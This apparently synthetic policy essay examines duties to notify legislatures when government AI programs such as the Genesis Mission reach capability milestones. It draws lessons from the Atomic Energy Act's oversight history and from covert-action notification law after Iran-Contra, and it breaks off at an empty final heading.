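# Duties to notify legislatures when government AI programs reach capability milestones

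## What a notification duty is, and which government AI programs it could cover

A notification duty is a legal obligation on the executive branch to tell named legislators that a defined event has happened or is about to happen. The United States has many such duties. Presidents must tell Congress about covert actions, the Pentagon must report weapons whose costs overrun by a set percentage, and since 2025 defense law has included a few provisions on artificial intelligence. These duties exist because a legislature cannot fund a secret program, write laws for it or question officials about it well without knowing that it exists. A notification duty for AI would require agencies to tell legislators when an advanced state AI program reaches a defined stage of progress (a milestone) or suffers an unplanned failure or breach (an incident).

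The older alternative is a standing duty, which requires an agency to keep a committee informed at all times, without tying reports to particular events. American atomic energy law supplied the model. Officials under a standing duty must judge what is worth reporting, and a notification duty tries to remove that judgment by naming the event in advance.

### The six parts of a duty

Suppose a legislature worries that an AI model in a government laboratory might learn to break into computer networks without help. It could write the following short statute, invented here to show the parts of a notification duty.

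| Part | What it settles | The invented statute |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or measurement that makes a notice due | A laboratory's model breaks into a protected test network with no human help |
| Clock | The deadline, and the moment from which it runs | 15 days from the test |
| Recipient | Who must hear | The armed services committees of both chambers |
| Contents | What the notice must say | The test results, who has access to the model, and the safeguards in place |
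| Exception | When officials may delay or withhold notice | 30 days' delay if the Secretary of Energy certifies that notice would expose an intelligence source |
| Sanction | What follows if no notice comes | A tenth of the program's money stays frozen until it does |

A weakness in one part of the duty can make the other parts ineffective. If the deadline ran from the day the Secretary "determines" that the test was valid, the Secretary could keep it from starting by never making that determination. If the laboratory never ran the test, no notice would be due even if the model had the ability. If a contractor owned the model, a lawyer could argue that it was not "a laboratory's model" and so fell outside the duty. A definition or exception that excludes an activity in this way is a carve-out. The frozen tenth is an example of fencing, which means withholding part of an agency's money until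 it delivers what a statute requires.

The hypothetical trigger is a capability trigger because it depends on what the model can do, not on its cost or the computing power used to build it. The legislature could also have required prior notice. The laboratory would then have to tell the committees before connecting the model to a live network, and perhaps wait some weeks, to give them time to object.

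### How classified information reaches Congress

Members of Congress need no security clearance, because their office makes them eligible to see classified material. In practice, their committee seats decide what they see. Three committees in each chamber handle most national security secrets. The armed services committees write the annual law that authorizes defense programs, and they also oversee the Energy Department's work on nuclear weapons. The intelligence committees oversee the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other intelligence agencies. The appropriations committees set the budgets for all of these programs and agencies. Officials brief members in secure rooms, where members and staff also read classified reports sent by the agencies.

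Staff do need clearances, and their help is important on a technical subject. Most legislators would learn little from an AI model's score on a hacking test unless an aide could ask how the laboratory ran the test and what it left out. The narrowest channel for notifying Congress, the Gang of Eight, usually excludes aides. The group consists of the four party leaders of Congress and the chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of the two intelligence committees. The law lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to this group, whose members usually hear it without staff and cannot discuss it with colleagues. Notice of certain special access programs, which have tighter limits on access than their classification alone would require, also reaches only a few committee leaders.

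### What the government builds, directs and buys

Frontier AI is a loose term. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, applies it to the most advanced and capable foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. A state AI program is frontier AI development that a government runs, owns or directs, including contractors' work. Private companies build the leading American models, so it is unclear how much of the government's AI work meets that definition.

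The nearest candidate is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), likens the effort to the Manhattan Project and puts the Department of Energy in charge. The department is to join its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data into one platform, and use it to train foundation models for particular sciences and build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to test hypotheses and automate research. The goals are in applied science. *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) lists problems including faster planning for the power grid, digitizing eight decades of nuclear research, and building laboratories that run their own experiments.

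The order requires the Secretary of Energy to report within one year and annually after that, so the first report fell due on 24 November 2026. The report goes to the President through the President's science adviser and the budget director, and the order names no congressional recipient. It must cover topics including the state of the platform, research results, student participation and partnerships with companies. An official could include a model's test results under the platform's "operational status and capabilities", but no item specifically requires reporting on dangerous abilities or security failures. A December 2025 House bill would give the order the force of law, according to *GENESIS Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker. That alone would make the report a statutory obligation, but it would still go to the President.

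Congress can ask about the Genesis Mission. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs it, testified before the House Science Committee in December 2025, as Zhang (2025), a reporter at the same institute, described. Legislators also control the budget, but they can learn little about Genesis from it, because a program spread over existing accounts can grow without its own budget line. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, traces most of the money to the department's regular appropriations and to the laboratories' discretionary research funds. The President's 2027 budget made no direct request for Genesis. It asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum technology that would support the mission, and the House had signaled that it would not provide the extra money. By November 2026, Gil was disputing reports that the office was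 diverting research funds to Genesis, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

The department also plans its own models, which it describes in terms more ambitious than the work itself. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) cites a provision of that year's budget law and announces a consortium with companies to develop "self-improving AI models for science and engineering". The notice does not define "self-improving". In debates about AI risk, self-improvement usually means AI that helps to build more capable successors, and a legislator might well want to hear about that first. Zhang reports that the consortium's award at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois was $30 million, a small sum for frontier development.

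"Super Intelligence" has also been used broadly. The term ordinarily means AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, but the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) applies it to a platform for managing geothermal reservoirs and a tool for designing microchips that survive extreme cold. The announcement puts the mission's first-year portfolio at 297 projects. A statute that used either phrase as its trigger, without a test for what qualifies, would require notice to Congress about projects such as the geothermal platform.

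The most concrete of the planned models is Genesis-Science-1, which the Department of Energy (2026) announced in August with Arcee, an American AI company. It will have open weights, meaning the department will publish the model's numerical parameters so that others can run and adapt it. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes training the model on the messy conditions of laboratory computing, such as old Fortran code, half-finished simulations and conflicting logs. The model is meant to carry research from plan to report inside a restricted environment that records its prompts, tool calls and code changes. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and the model will not have blanket access to department systems. The government clearly directs this work, but the model may not count as frontier AI, since the department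 presents it as a specialist's tool and does not promise that it will rival the leading general models. The records would be useful either way, because an agency that logs what a model did already has most of the information a notice would contain.

National security agencies follow a separate directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. It directs agencies to prefer commercial and open-source models and to adopt them quickly from several suppliers. Agencies may develop AI internally where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The memorandum also called for a plan for high-security AI computing facilities and a test range, as well as a classified annex, both within 90 days. It told the Energy Department to use Genesis for national security missions too. These clauses permit a secret state AI program,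 though they do not require one. They also complicate the choice of which committees to notify, because Genesis now falls partly to the science committees, which do most of their work in public, and partly to the armed services committees.

The memorandum contains a small notification duty, with a trigger, a deadline and recipients. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and an agency head who grants a waiver must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which a mission depends without the government's knowledge and approval. The executive therefore gets advance notice of changes to its models, but the memorandum does not require any such notice to legislators.

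The Pentagon, which the administration calls the War Department, buys access to frontier models on a large scale. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. In May 2026, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, it agreed with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put frontier AI on its classified networks. Vincent notes that the list does not include Anthropic, which had quarreled with the department over limits on military use of its models. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's grades for classified data. More than 1.3 million of its personnel had already used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, in five months.

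Use of this kind is not development, so a duty limited to state AI programs would not cover most of it. The boundary could blur if a company retrained its model on secret data at the department's direction, because the result would be a new system that the state had directed and that nobody outside the classified network could examine. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* mentions a planned working group on emerging AI capabilities and lists members from the AI companies, the cloud providers and the department, but no legislators.

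These programs are far from a nationalized project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI as the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Two years later, no public program fits that description. The government does not own the leading general models or command the companies that train them, and the stated aim of Genesis is scientific productivity. Power Magazine (2026) reported that Genesis plans include clusters of about 10,000 AI processors each at two national laboratories in 2026 and one of 100,000 at Argonne in 2027. The department plans to use them to train fast approximations of slow physical simulations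 and to customize frontier models for science, which implies that the frontier models come from elsewhere. A notification duty enacted now would therefore apply to little existing work. Its main use would be to put the rule in place before a larger or more secret program began, while the officials who would have to comply have less to lose from it.

### Why legislators might learn late

Legislators could learn of a new capability late even if nobody tried to hide it. A large model's abilities grow over weeks or months of training, sometimes unnoticed until someone tests for them. Further training sharpens particular skills, and connecting the model to software tools can extend what it does without changing the model. Staff at the organization that built it may then use it for months before any wider release, a stage known as internal deployment. Outsiders can try a commercial model once it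 is released, but they might never be able to try a classified government model. Annual reporting is poorly suited to this pace. For Genesis-Science-1, the Department of Energy (2026) closed the first round of applications to supply training data on 14 August and wanted the data from successful applicants by 28 August. Under the Genesis order's calendar, a model that crossed a threshold in December might not appear in a report until the following November, and that report would go to the President.

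## The Atomic Energy Act: a standing duty to keep Congress informed

An annual report can leave its readers a year behind events. In 1946 Congress tried to avoid that problem with the nuclear weapons program, which only a few of its leaders had known about during the war. The Atomic Energy Act gave the program to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee it. Under section 15(b), the Commission "shall keep the joint committee fully and currently informed" about its activities. According to the first section of the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), Congress was to be "currently informed" so that it could pass further laws as needed.

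The clause named no events and set no deadline, so in practice the Atomic Energy Commission decided when to inform the Joint Committee. The Act also required a public report every six months, but the report could not include secrets. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) told the presiding officers of both chambers that it discussed secret matters with the Joint Committee "at appropriate times".

When Congress rewrote the law in 1954, Section 202 of the new Act kept the Commission's duty and placed the same duty on the Defense Department for all matters within the department relating to the development, use or application of atomic energy. Other agencies had to supply whatever the committee requested, a weaker duty because members must know enough to ask. Before 1954, other agencies did not have even that duty. When members wondered in March 1951 whether a promise to an ally could delay the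 use of American nuclear weapons, their chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, had to ask the Secretary of State in a letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon)* (1951), although he thought he already knew the answer.

### What the committee learned, and when

For at least its first two years, the committee did not know how many bombs the country had. In *Address by Senator Brien McMahon Before the Economic Club of Detroit*, McMahon (1949) admitted that he did not know the number, though he was the main author of the 1946 Act, had sat on the committee from the start, and had just become its chairman. He argued that without the figure, Congress could not judge how large an army to pay for or whether the Commission was doing its main job well.

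McMahon called the committee "indisputably entitled" to the figure under the law but had not decided whether its members should ask for it. Every extra person who knew the number made a leak more likely. He also doubted that members could do much with a number they could not repeat. For example, one of Michigan's senators, Arthur Vandenberg, sat on the committee, but the other, Homer Ferguson, did not. Ferguson could hardly vote on taxes or the size of the armed forces on Vandenberg's word alone.

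House appropriators, who controlled the Commission's money, had learned no more. The Ashburton Guardian's *ATOMIC BOMBS* (1948), a wire report in a New Zealand newspaper, quoted members of Congress who had heard secret testimony from David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman. He had told them the supply was "adequate" but had given no exact figures.

In February 1949 McMahon suggested studying whether to publish the number of weapons in the stockpile, and President Truman told Lilienthal that the subject was not open to debate. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that the committee's staff director, William Borden, was still raising the question of access to stockpile data that September. The committee eventually got the figures. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* recounts that Senator Stuart Symington, a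 veteran of the Armed Services Committee, learned how many nuclear weapons the military had and where they were only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. The government did not publish an official figure for the current arsenal until May 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

The best-documented case of late notice began on 7 February 1949, when employees at Argonne National Laboratory found that a bottle holding about 289 grams of uranium was missing. They told the Commission's local security officer a week later. The Chicago office thought someone had misplaced the bottle or emptied it into a scrap can, so it had a technician look for it and did not tell Washington until 21 March. The commissioners were formally told on 13 April, and the Commission told McMahon on 27 April, 79 days after the discovery. Because headquarters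 knew nothing for more than half of that time, even a scrupulous Commission could not have told the committee in February. A government AI program would have the same gap between the laboratory staff who first notice a loss or a surprising test result and the senior officials who must notify the legislature.

The story reached the newspapers on 18 May. That afternoon the Commission's general manager told the committee that the laboratory had recovered all but about four grams. Representative Sterling Cole called the delay between discovery and action inexcusable, and Lilienthal later conceded to a Senate subcommittee that the Commission had moved too slowly. The Act set no penalty, but the affair did political damage. On 22 May Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, McMahon's Republican predecessor as chairman, demanded Lilienthal's resignation, citing "incredible mismanagement". The committee held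 hearings all summer before its majority cleared the Commission.

The president could also withhold information. In March 1948 Truman barred the release of personnel records to Congress. He was responding to the House Un-American Activities Committee, but his order also cut off the Joint Committee. The Commission asked for an exception but didn't get one. On 8 April, Lilienthal and the Attorney General worked out a compromise that restored access.

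Truman intervened again after the first Soviet nuclear test. An Air Force plane picked up radioactive traces on 3 September 1949, and by 14 September most of the officials who had seen the evidence were convinced. Hewlett and Duncan write that the commissioners did not want to anger the committee by failing to keep it "fully and currently informed", but agreed to wait for firmer proof. A scientific panel supplied that proof on 19 September. Truman still delayed, citing a British currency crisis and other troubles abroad, and took responsibility for keeping the news from the committee. He told McMahon on 22 September. Other members heard the next morning, in a briefing that ended as the White House gave the news to the press. By then some 300 people knew, and British officials had known of the suspected test since 9 September because the Air Force wanted their help in collecting samples.

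It is unclear whether this delay broke the law, because the Air Force ran the detection system and the 1946 duty covered only the Commission's own activities. The Air Force's role probably became a weaker defense in 1954, when Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department.

The committee heard about the hydrogen bomb at a much earlier stage. This weapon would get its energy from fusing light atoms and could in theory be unlimited in size, but in 1949 nobody knew how to make one work. On 29 September, six days after news of the Soviet atomic test became public, Borden's staff report urged a concerted effort to build it. Commission officials told members about their plans to test the principle and about the main obstacles. The committee may even have heard before the president did, since Truman seemed to know nothing about it when an aide sounded him out that autumn.

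Members learned much of the rest outside official channels. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, Berkeley physicists who wanted the weapon, had lunch with McMahon on 10 October. A week later McMahon asked the Commission for a special report. Three members visited the Los Alamos laboratory, where the physicist Edward Teller argued for building the weapon. On 30 October the Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out program. The commissioners discussed the advice with McMahon the next day, and McMahon told Teller that it made him sick. He then pressed Truman directly in a letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*. He called the decision one of the gravest ever to face a president and argued against opponents of a crash effort. In a letter of 31 January 1950, now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's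 Secretary's Files* (1950), Truman directed the Commission to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible.

Truman made this decision after a report from a special committee of his National Security Council. The congressional committee received credit for it, according to one scholar whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, but that overstates its role. Its members did know early enough to lobby Truman for months, and they used what they knew to speed the program up. Oppenheimer complained that the congressional committee had wanted "something tangible to chew on" since the Soviet test and had found it in the new bomb.

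### What gave the duty its force

The wording of the Commission's duty cannot alone explain the committee's success, because it hardly changed in thirty years while the committee's influence varied greatly. Scholars cited by the Congressional Research Service describe the committee as fairly passive from 1947 to 1949 and forceful afterward.

The committee's staff helped it stay informed. It employed 14 people by the end of 1947 and later averaged about 20, while the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. It could also borrow personnel and facilities from the agencies. Borden's staff drafted detailed questions about production goals and targets.

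The committee could also use what it learned to write legislation. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times with power to report bills, and all atomic energy bills went to it. If the two chambers passed different versions, its own members usually negotiated the final text. At first it had less control over funding, because the 1946 Act authorized the Commission's work permanently. From 1954 the Commission needed the committee's authorization bills for new construction, and from 1963 it needed them for all its activities. Having to seek authorization every year gave the Commission a strong reason to keep the committee informed.

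Lewis Strauss, who became the Commission's chairman in 1953, tested these powers by withholding some information, arguing that he also advised President Eisenhower in confidence. The committee could not penalize him for this, but its senators held the hearings on nominations to the Commission. Strauss declined another term in 1958 after years of conflict with the committee. His successor, John McCone, was confirmed only after he assured members that he shared their view of how to run the agency. The committee thus regained its position, but this took years from the time Strauss began withholding information.

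Other congressional committees could not see much of what the Joint Committee saw, and the 1946 Act required its members to report to their own chambers only "from time to time". In 1974 Congress passed a bill to make those reports annual, and the Atomic Energy Commission raised no objection. Critics thought the committee had grown too close to the program. Symington was shocked by its ties to the Commission and the Pentagon, and the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

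In 1977, the U.S. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the single specialist committee that had made the duty to inform Congress effective, but kept the duty itself. The Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now had to keep the relevant committees of each chamber "fully and currently informed", and the Defense and State departments had a similar duty.

### Notice tied to particular events

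The Atomic Energy Act also required prior notice of particular acts. In 1951 Congress required the Commission to lay any proposed exchange of secret atomic data with another country before the committee for 30 days. Similar rules followed, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) listed them in a public pamphlet. The table gives some examples.

| Proposed act | Waiting period after notice |
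|---|---|
| Agreement with another country on civil nuclear energy | 30 days |
| Nuclear agreement with an ally for mutual defense | 60 days, during which Congress could block it |
| Adding a substance to the legal class that includes plutonium | 30 days |
| Setting a guaranteed price for plutonium from licensed producers | 45 days |
| Setting terms for enriching customers' uranium | 45 days |

Most of these periods ran only while Congress was in session, so officials could not let them expire during a summer recess. The committee usually held a hearing promptly, and for many of the rules it could shorten or waive the wait by written resolution. For a civil agreement, the president also had to determine in writing that it would not create an unreasonable risk to security. The agreement could not take effect until the waiting period ended, which made compliance easy to check. Congress could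 block a military agreement by resolution, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not overrule executive actions this way without passing a law.

The rules in the pamphlet cover foreign agreements, materials, prices and contracts. None requires a waiting period before the government designs, tests or deploys a new American weapon. To learn of these milestones, which mattered most to national defense, the committee could rely only on the standing duty to keep it informed and on its own persistence.

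The waiting period was a precise rule that gave members a chance to examine an agreement, but it did not settle what the Act allowed the agreement to contain. In July 1956 Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, wrote to Eisenhower about agreements that would share secret reactor data with other countries (Anderson 1956). The administration had negotiated them under an opinion from the Attorney General, but the committee read the 1954 Act differently. Anderson accepted that officials had acted in good faith and attributed the dispute to "honest differences of opinion". The committee did not object to sharing one reactor design that had immediate civilian uses.

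### The two forms compared

A standing duty has no gaps in its wording, but it is rarely clear when it has been breached. If the 1946 Act had also required notice within ten days of discovering the loss of more than 100 grams of uranium, the Commission would have been in breach on 18 February 1949, whatever its excuse. The standing duty set no such date, so officials could say that staff were still searching, that the bottle would probably turn up, or that the committee did not need to hear about every misplaced container. The word "fully" was no easier to enforce than "currently". The committee went without the stockpile figure for more than two years, and its chairman was unsure whether it should ask.

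A duty to report only specific events would have done little to inform the committee about the hydrogen bomb. When members discussed the weapon in September 1949, nobody had a workable design, tested one, or decided to build it. If the law had required notice only of the first test, the committee would not have been notified until well after Truman's decision. Notice of the decision itself would have come too late for members to influence it. The standing duty covered plans that were still uncertain.

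If the deadline for notifying Congress had run only from the time officials "determined" that a bomb had exploded, they could easily have delayed it after the Soviet test. The Defense Secretary, Louis Johnson, still sided with the doubters even after a colleague told him that 95 percent of the experts accepted the evidence. Truman was unsure on 20 September, the day after the scientific panel reached its conclusion.

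Many later statutes combine a standing duty to inform with specific triggers for notice, for two reasons. A trigger with a deadline gives legislators a date on which they can show that an agency broke the law. A standing duty gives officials less to gain from reading the trigger narrowly, because an official who argues that an event falls outside the definition must still explain why the committee should not have heard about it. The 1954 Act already had both, since section 202 set the general rule and waiting periods applied to acts that members might want to stop. The law on the intelligence committees also pairs a "fully and currently informed" clause with specific rules, including rules for covert action.

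## Covert action: written findings, prior notice and the Iran-Contra delay

A covert action is an operation meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. From the 1940s to the mid-1970s, Congress left such operations almost entirely to the executive. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 barred the CIA from carrying them out unless the president found each one important to national security, a determination that became known as a finding. The president also had to report each operation "in a timely fashion" to the relevant committees, which numbered as many as eight. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988) records that presidents complied in all but two cases, both during the 1980 hostage crisis in Iran.

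The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the number of committees that had to be notified from eight to two and made prior notice the norm. Agency heads had to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including of any "significant anticipated intelligence activity". In extraordinary circumstances, the president could limit prior notice to the Gang of Eight. A president who gave no prior notice had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why.

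Congress left the law vague on purpose. President Carter maintained that he might sometimes have to act without telling Congress first, and the drafters avoided a confrontation by letting both sides keep their views. The duty to give prior notice applied only as far as it was consistent with the constitutional powers of each branch. The text did not include the limits that two senators had in mind. Senator Dee Huddleston, the lead sponsor, believed that a president could withhold prior notice only when there was no time to give it, and Senator Daniel Inouye could imagine withholding it only if the country were under attack.

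The first serious dispute came in 1984, when the committees learned that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbors without adequately notifying them. CIA director William Casey then signed an agreement on which steps within an approved operation required fresh notice. A June 1986 addendum promised prior notice whenever an operation would supply "significant military equipment" for the first time. President Reagan had already approved secret missile sales to Iran, as the Congressional Research Service (2006) points out.

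### The Iran arms sales

In the summer of 1985 Israel proposed selling missiles to Iran in return for seven American hostages held in Lebanon. The United States had an arms embargo against Iran, and the secretaries of state and defense opposed the plan. The main dates come from *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
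| August and September 1985 | Israel ships 504 anti-tank missiles with Reagan's approval, and one hostage goes free. Reagan signs no finding. |
| November 1985 | Israel ships 18 anti-aircraft missiles. No hostage goes free. |
| Early December 1985 | Reagan signs a finding that claims to authorize the November shipment retroactively. |
| 17 January 1986 | Reagan signs a finding for direct American sales. |
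| February 1986 | The United States sells Iran 1,000 anti-tank missiles. No hostage goes free. |
| May 1986 | American envoys fly to Tehran with missile parts and return without any hostages. |
| July 1986 | A second hostage goes free, and the remaining parts follow. |
| November 1986 | A third hostage goes free. A Beirut weekly reveals the sales. |
| 17 December 1986 | The Justice Department defends the delay in notifying Congress. |

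An early draft of the January finding contained the usual instruction to report the operation to the intelligence committees, but the CIA's general counsel replaced that instruction. In the signed version, printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Text of Reagan 'Finding' That OKd Arms Sale* (1987), Reagan told the CIA director to "refrain from reporting" the finding to Congress "until I otherwise direct", citing the operation's "extreme sensitivity and security risks". The order had no end date, and Congress learned of the sales from the press more than nine months later. It learned of the December finding only from the compelled testimony of John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, who had destroyed the document because he thought its release would embarrass the president.

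The staff of the National Security Council, the president's advisory body on foreign policy, was also secretly supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Congress had cut off money for the Contras' military operations, and the staff used some of the profits from the Iran sales to support them. Reagan signed no finding for this operation and later denied knowing about it.

The congressional Iran-Contra committees judged the two failures differently in *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987). They concluded that the silence about the Contra operation "violated" the 1980 Act, because only the president could decide to delay notice and he had not done so. Reagan had decided to keep the Iran sales from Congress, and the committees concluded only that this delay "abused whatever flexibility Congress built into the statute". The Act's vague deadline made it harder to say that he had broken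 the law.

### The Justice Department's reading of "timely"

Charles Cooper, who headed the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, issued *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* on 17 December 1986. He concluded that the president had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify Congress. On this reading, notice was timely if it came as soon as the president judged that telling the committees would not endanger the operation.

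Cooper began with the Constitution, which gives the president the "executive Power". He took this to include every power over foreign affairs that the Constitution does not assign elsewhere, and he put secret negotiations and intelligence operations at the core of that authority. He relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. He also cited older cases on the president's power to protect Americans abroad, which he applied to the hostages.

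From this Cooper concluded that Congress could not use its oversight powers or funding conditions to take over decisions that belonged to the president, and that a law that came close to doing so had to be read to leave the president as much discretion as possible. He thought "timely" was vague enough to allow such a reading, and contrasted it with "fully and currently informed", which a Senate report had interpreted as requiring notice "forthwith, without delay". He added that several related operations might count as one undertaking, in which case the president could wait until the last of them was over to notify Congress.

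Cooper was open about some of the opinion's weaknesses. Congress had authorized the president's action in *Curtiss-Wright*, so critics regard the Court's broad remarks about presidential power as unnecessary to the decision. Cooper acknowledged this criticism but disagreed with it. He also said he had written under "urgent time pressures" and had not tried to cover all the arguments on both sides.

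### The answer from Congress

The Iran-Contra investigators replied that the history of the 1980 Act supported only one reason for withholding prior notice, a lack of time, and Reagan had had months. They also rejected the claim that a leak from Congress would have endangered the hostages. The committees often held secrets on which American lives depended, and the administration had shared this one with Iranian and Israeli officials, private businessmen, and an Iranian middleman who had failed several CIA lie detector tests. They inferred that the administration kept quiet because it expected Congress to object, and that it might have dropped the plan rather than disclose it.

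The leak argument was weak on these facts, but the investigators' broader point matters more for drafting a law. Every covert action has a strong case for secrecy. If that is enough to justify delay, a president can delay notice of any operation, including those that most need outside criticism.

The Senate Intelligence Committee answered the constitutional argument in its 1988 report. It accepted that Congress could not regulate powers that belong to the president alone, such as receiving ambassadors, but denied that covert action was one of them. Covert actions cost money that Congress must appropriate, and they can lead to wars that Congress has the power to declare. The committee also argued that a duty to report would leave the president free to act even if every member objected, because it wanted "only an effective voice in the process" and not a veto. It added that since 1980 the committees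 or the Gang of Eight had received prior notice of every covert action outside the Iran-Contra affair, including some that put lives at risk.

This distinction is probably the best reply to Cooper, since a duty to inform leaves the decision with the president. It does not fully answer him, because some operations might depend on a foreign partner who would withdraw if Congress knew. The courts could settle the question, but the conferees on the 1991 law treated it as still open.

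Cooper's argument depends on diplomacy, secret operations and the safety of Americans abroad. It would be harder to apply to a state AI program, because training a model at an Energy Department laboratory, for example, involves none of these directly. Cooper also accepted that Congress can usually show a legitimate need for information about departments that it funds and regulates. A president could still claim authority as commander in chief over a military model.

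### From a 48-hour rule to "a few days"

The investigators recommended notifying Congress of every finding within 48 hours of its approval, even in an emergency. Reagan's 1987 directive, which grew partly out of talks with the Senate Intelligence Committee, required written findings and banned retroactive ones. It required only that a White House planning group reconsider any delay in notifying Congress at least every ten days, so notice could be delayed indefinitely as long as the group kept agreeing.

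The Senate committee approved a bill with the 48-hour limit by 13 to 2. As a concession to secrecy, the bill let a president at first tell only the four party leaders, but the president would have to reconsider that restriction each week and give the leaders a statement confirming it. The administration opposed the fixed limit. The Senate passed the bill, but it never reached the House floor.

The first Bush administration softened its predecessor's position without abandoning it. *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action*, a White House memo (Rostow, 1989), describes a draft letter that reinterpreted Cooper's opinion as allowing a president to withhold notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to human life, until those circumstances ended. That October, President Bush promised senators that he would give prior notice in almost all cases and would otherwise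 notify Congress "within a few days". He said he would rely on his constitutional powers if he waited longer.

Congress tried to turn the promise into a rule. In the explanatory statement for a 1990 bill, it interpreted "timely" as "within a few days", with no exceptions. Bush (1990) vetoed the bill, mainly because it treated some requests to foreign governments as covert actions, but he also called this reading of "timely" unconstitutional. The next year's version kept the word "timely". In *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991), the House-Senate conference committee rejected Cooper's opinion and endorsed "a few days" as the right meaning, but conceded that this reading could not bind a president whom the Constitution allowed to wait longer. The House passed the compromise by 419 votes to 4, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

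When he signed the bill on 14 August, Bush (1991) noted with approval that the rule on timely notice had not changed in substance. He also reserved the authority to withhold information if disclosing it could significantly impair foreign relations, national security or the executive's work.

### The law clause by clause

The 1991 law, now sections 3091 to 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, repealed Hughes-Ryan. Section 3091 makes the president personally responsible for keeping the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", a duty that previously fell on agency heads. It also makes clear that the committees' approval is not required. Section 3092 covers intelligence activities other than covert action, including significant failures.

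Many of the rules for findings in Section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, correspond to something that went wrong in 1985 and 1986. A finding must be in writing. If there is no time to write one, someone must record the president's decision when it is made and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve anything that has already happened, as the December 1985 finding tried to do. It must list every agency that will fund the operation or take a significant part in it, and state whether outsiders will do so. The requirement for a finding covers the whole government, including the National Security Council staff. A related section bars spending on a covert action until the finding exists.

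The 48-hour limit applies only to the paperwork. The deadline for telling Congress depends on which of three routes the president uses.

| Route | Who hears | When | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Both intelligence committees | As soon as possible after approval, and before the operation begins | None |
| Limited | The Gang of Eight, and any other congressional leaders the president adds | The same | Written reasons, renewed within every 180 days unless all committee members get access |
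| Delayed | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion" | A statement of reasons, not expressly in writing |

However Congress is notified, the chairman of each intelligence committee must receive a signed copy of the finding. This makes it harder for an official to destroy the record of a finding, as Poindexter did, because the chairmen would still have their copies.

In 2010, Congress tightened the rules for notifying only a few leaders of a covert operation. The president already had to explain why notice was limited, but the explanation did not have to be in writing and never expired. Now the president must also tell the other committee members that a limited notice exists and give them a general description of it. The White House must record who received the notice and when.

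The same amendments addressed operations that grow after approval. The law already required notice of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. Since 2010 the president has had to consider six factors in deciding what qualifies, including the risk of deaths, the cost, and whether the activity needs wider authority for research, development or operations. A similar list could help a legislature follow an AI program whose abilities grow after approval.

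This law would itself cover few AI milestones. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that the law applies to cyber capabilities when they are part of a covert action, so secretly using an AI model to sabotage a foreign network could require a finding. Building the model would not require one, because development at home does not in itself influence conditions abroad. The definition of covert action also excludes some activities, including "traditional" military ones.

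### Drafting a deadline that works

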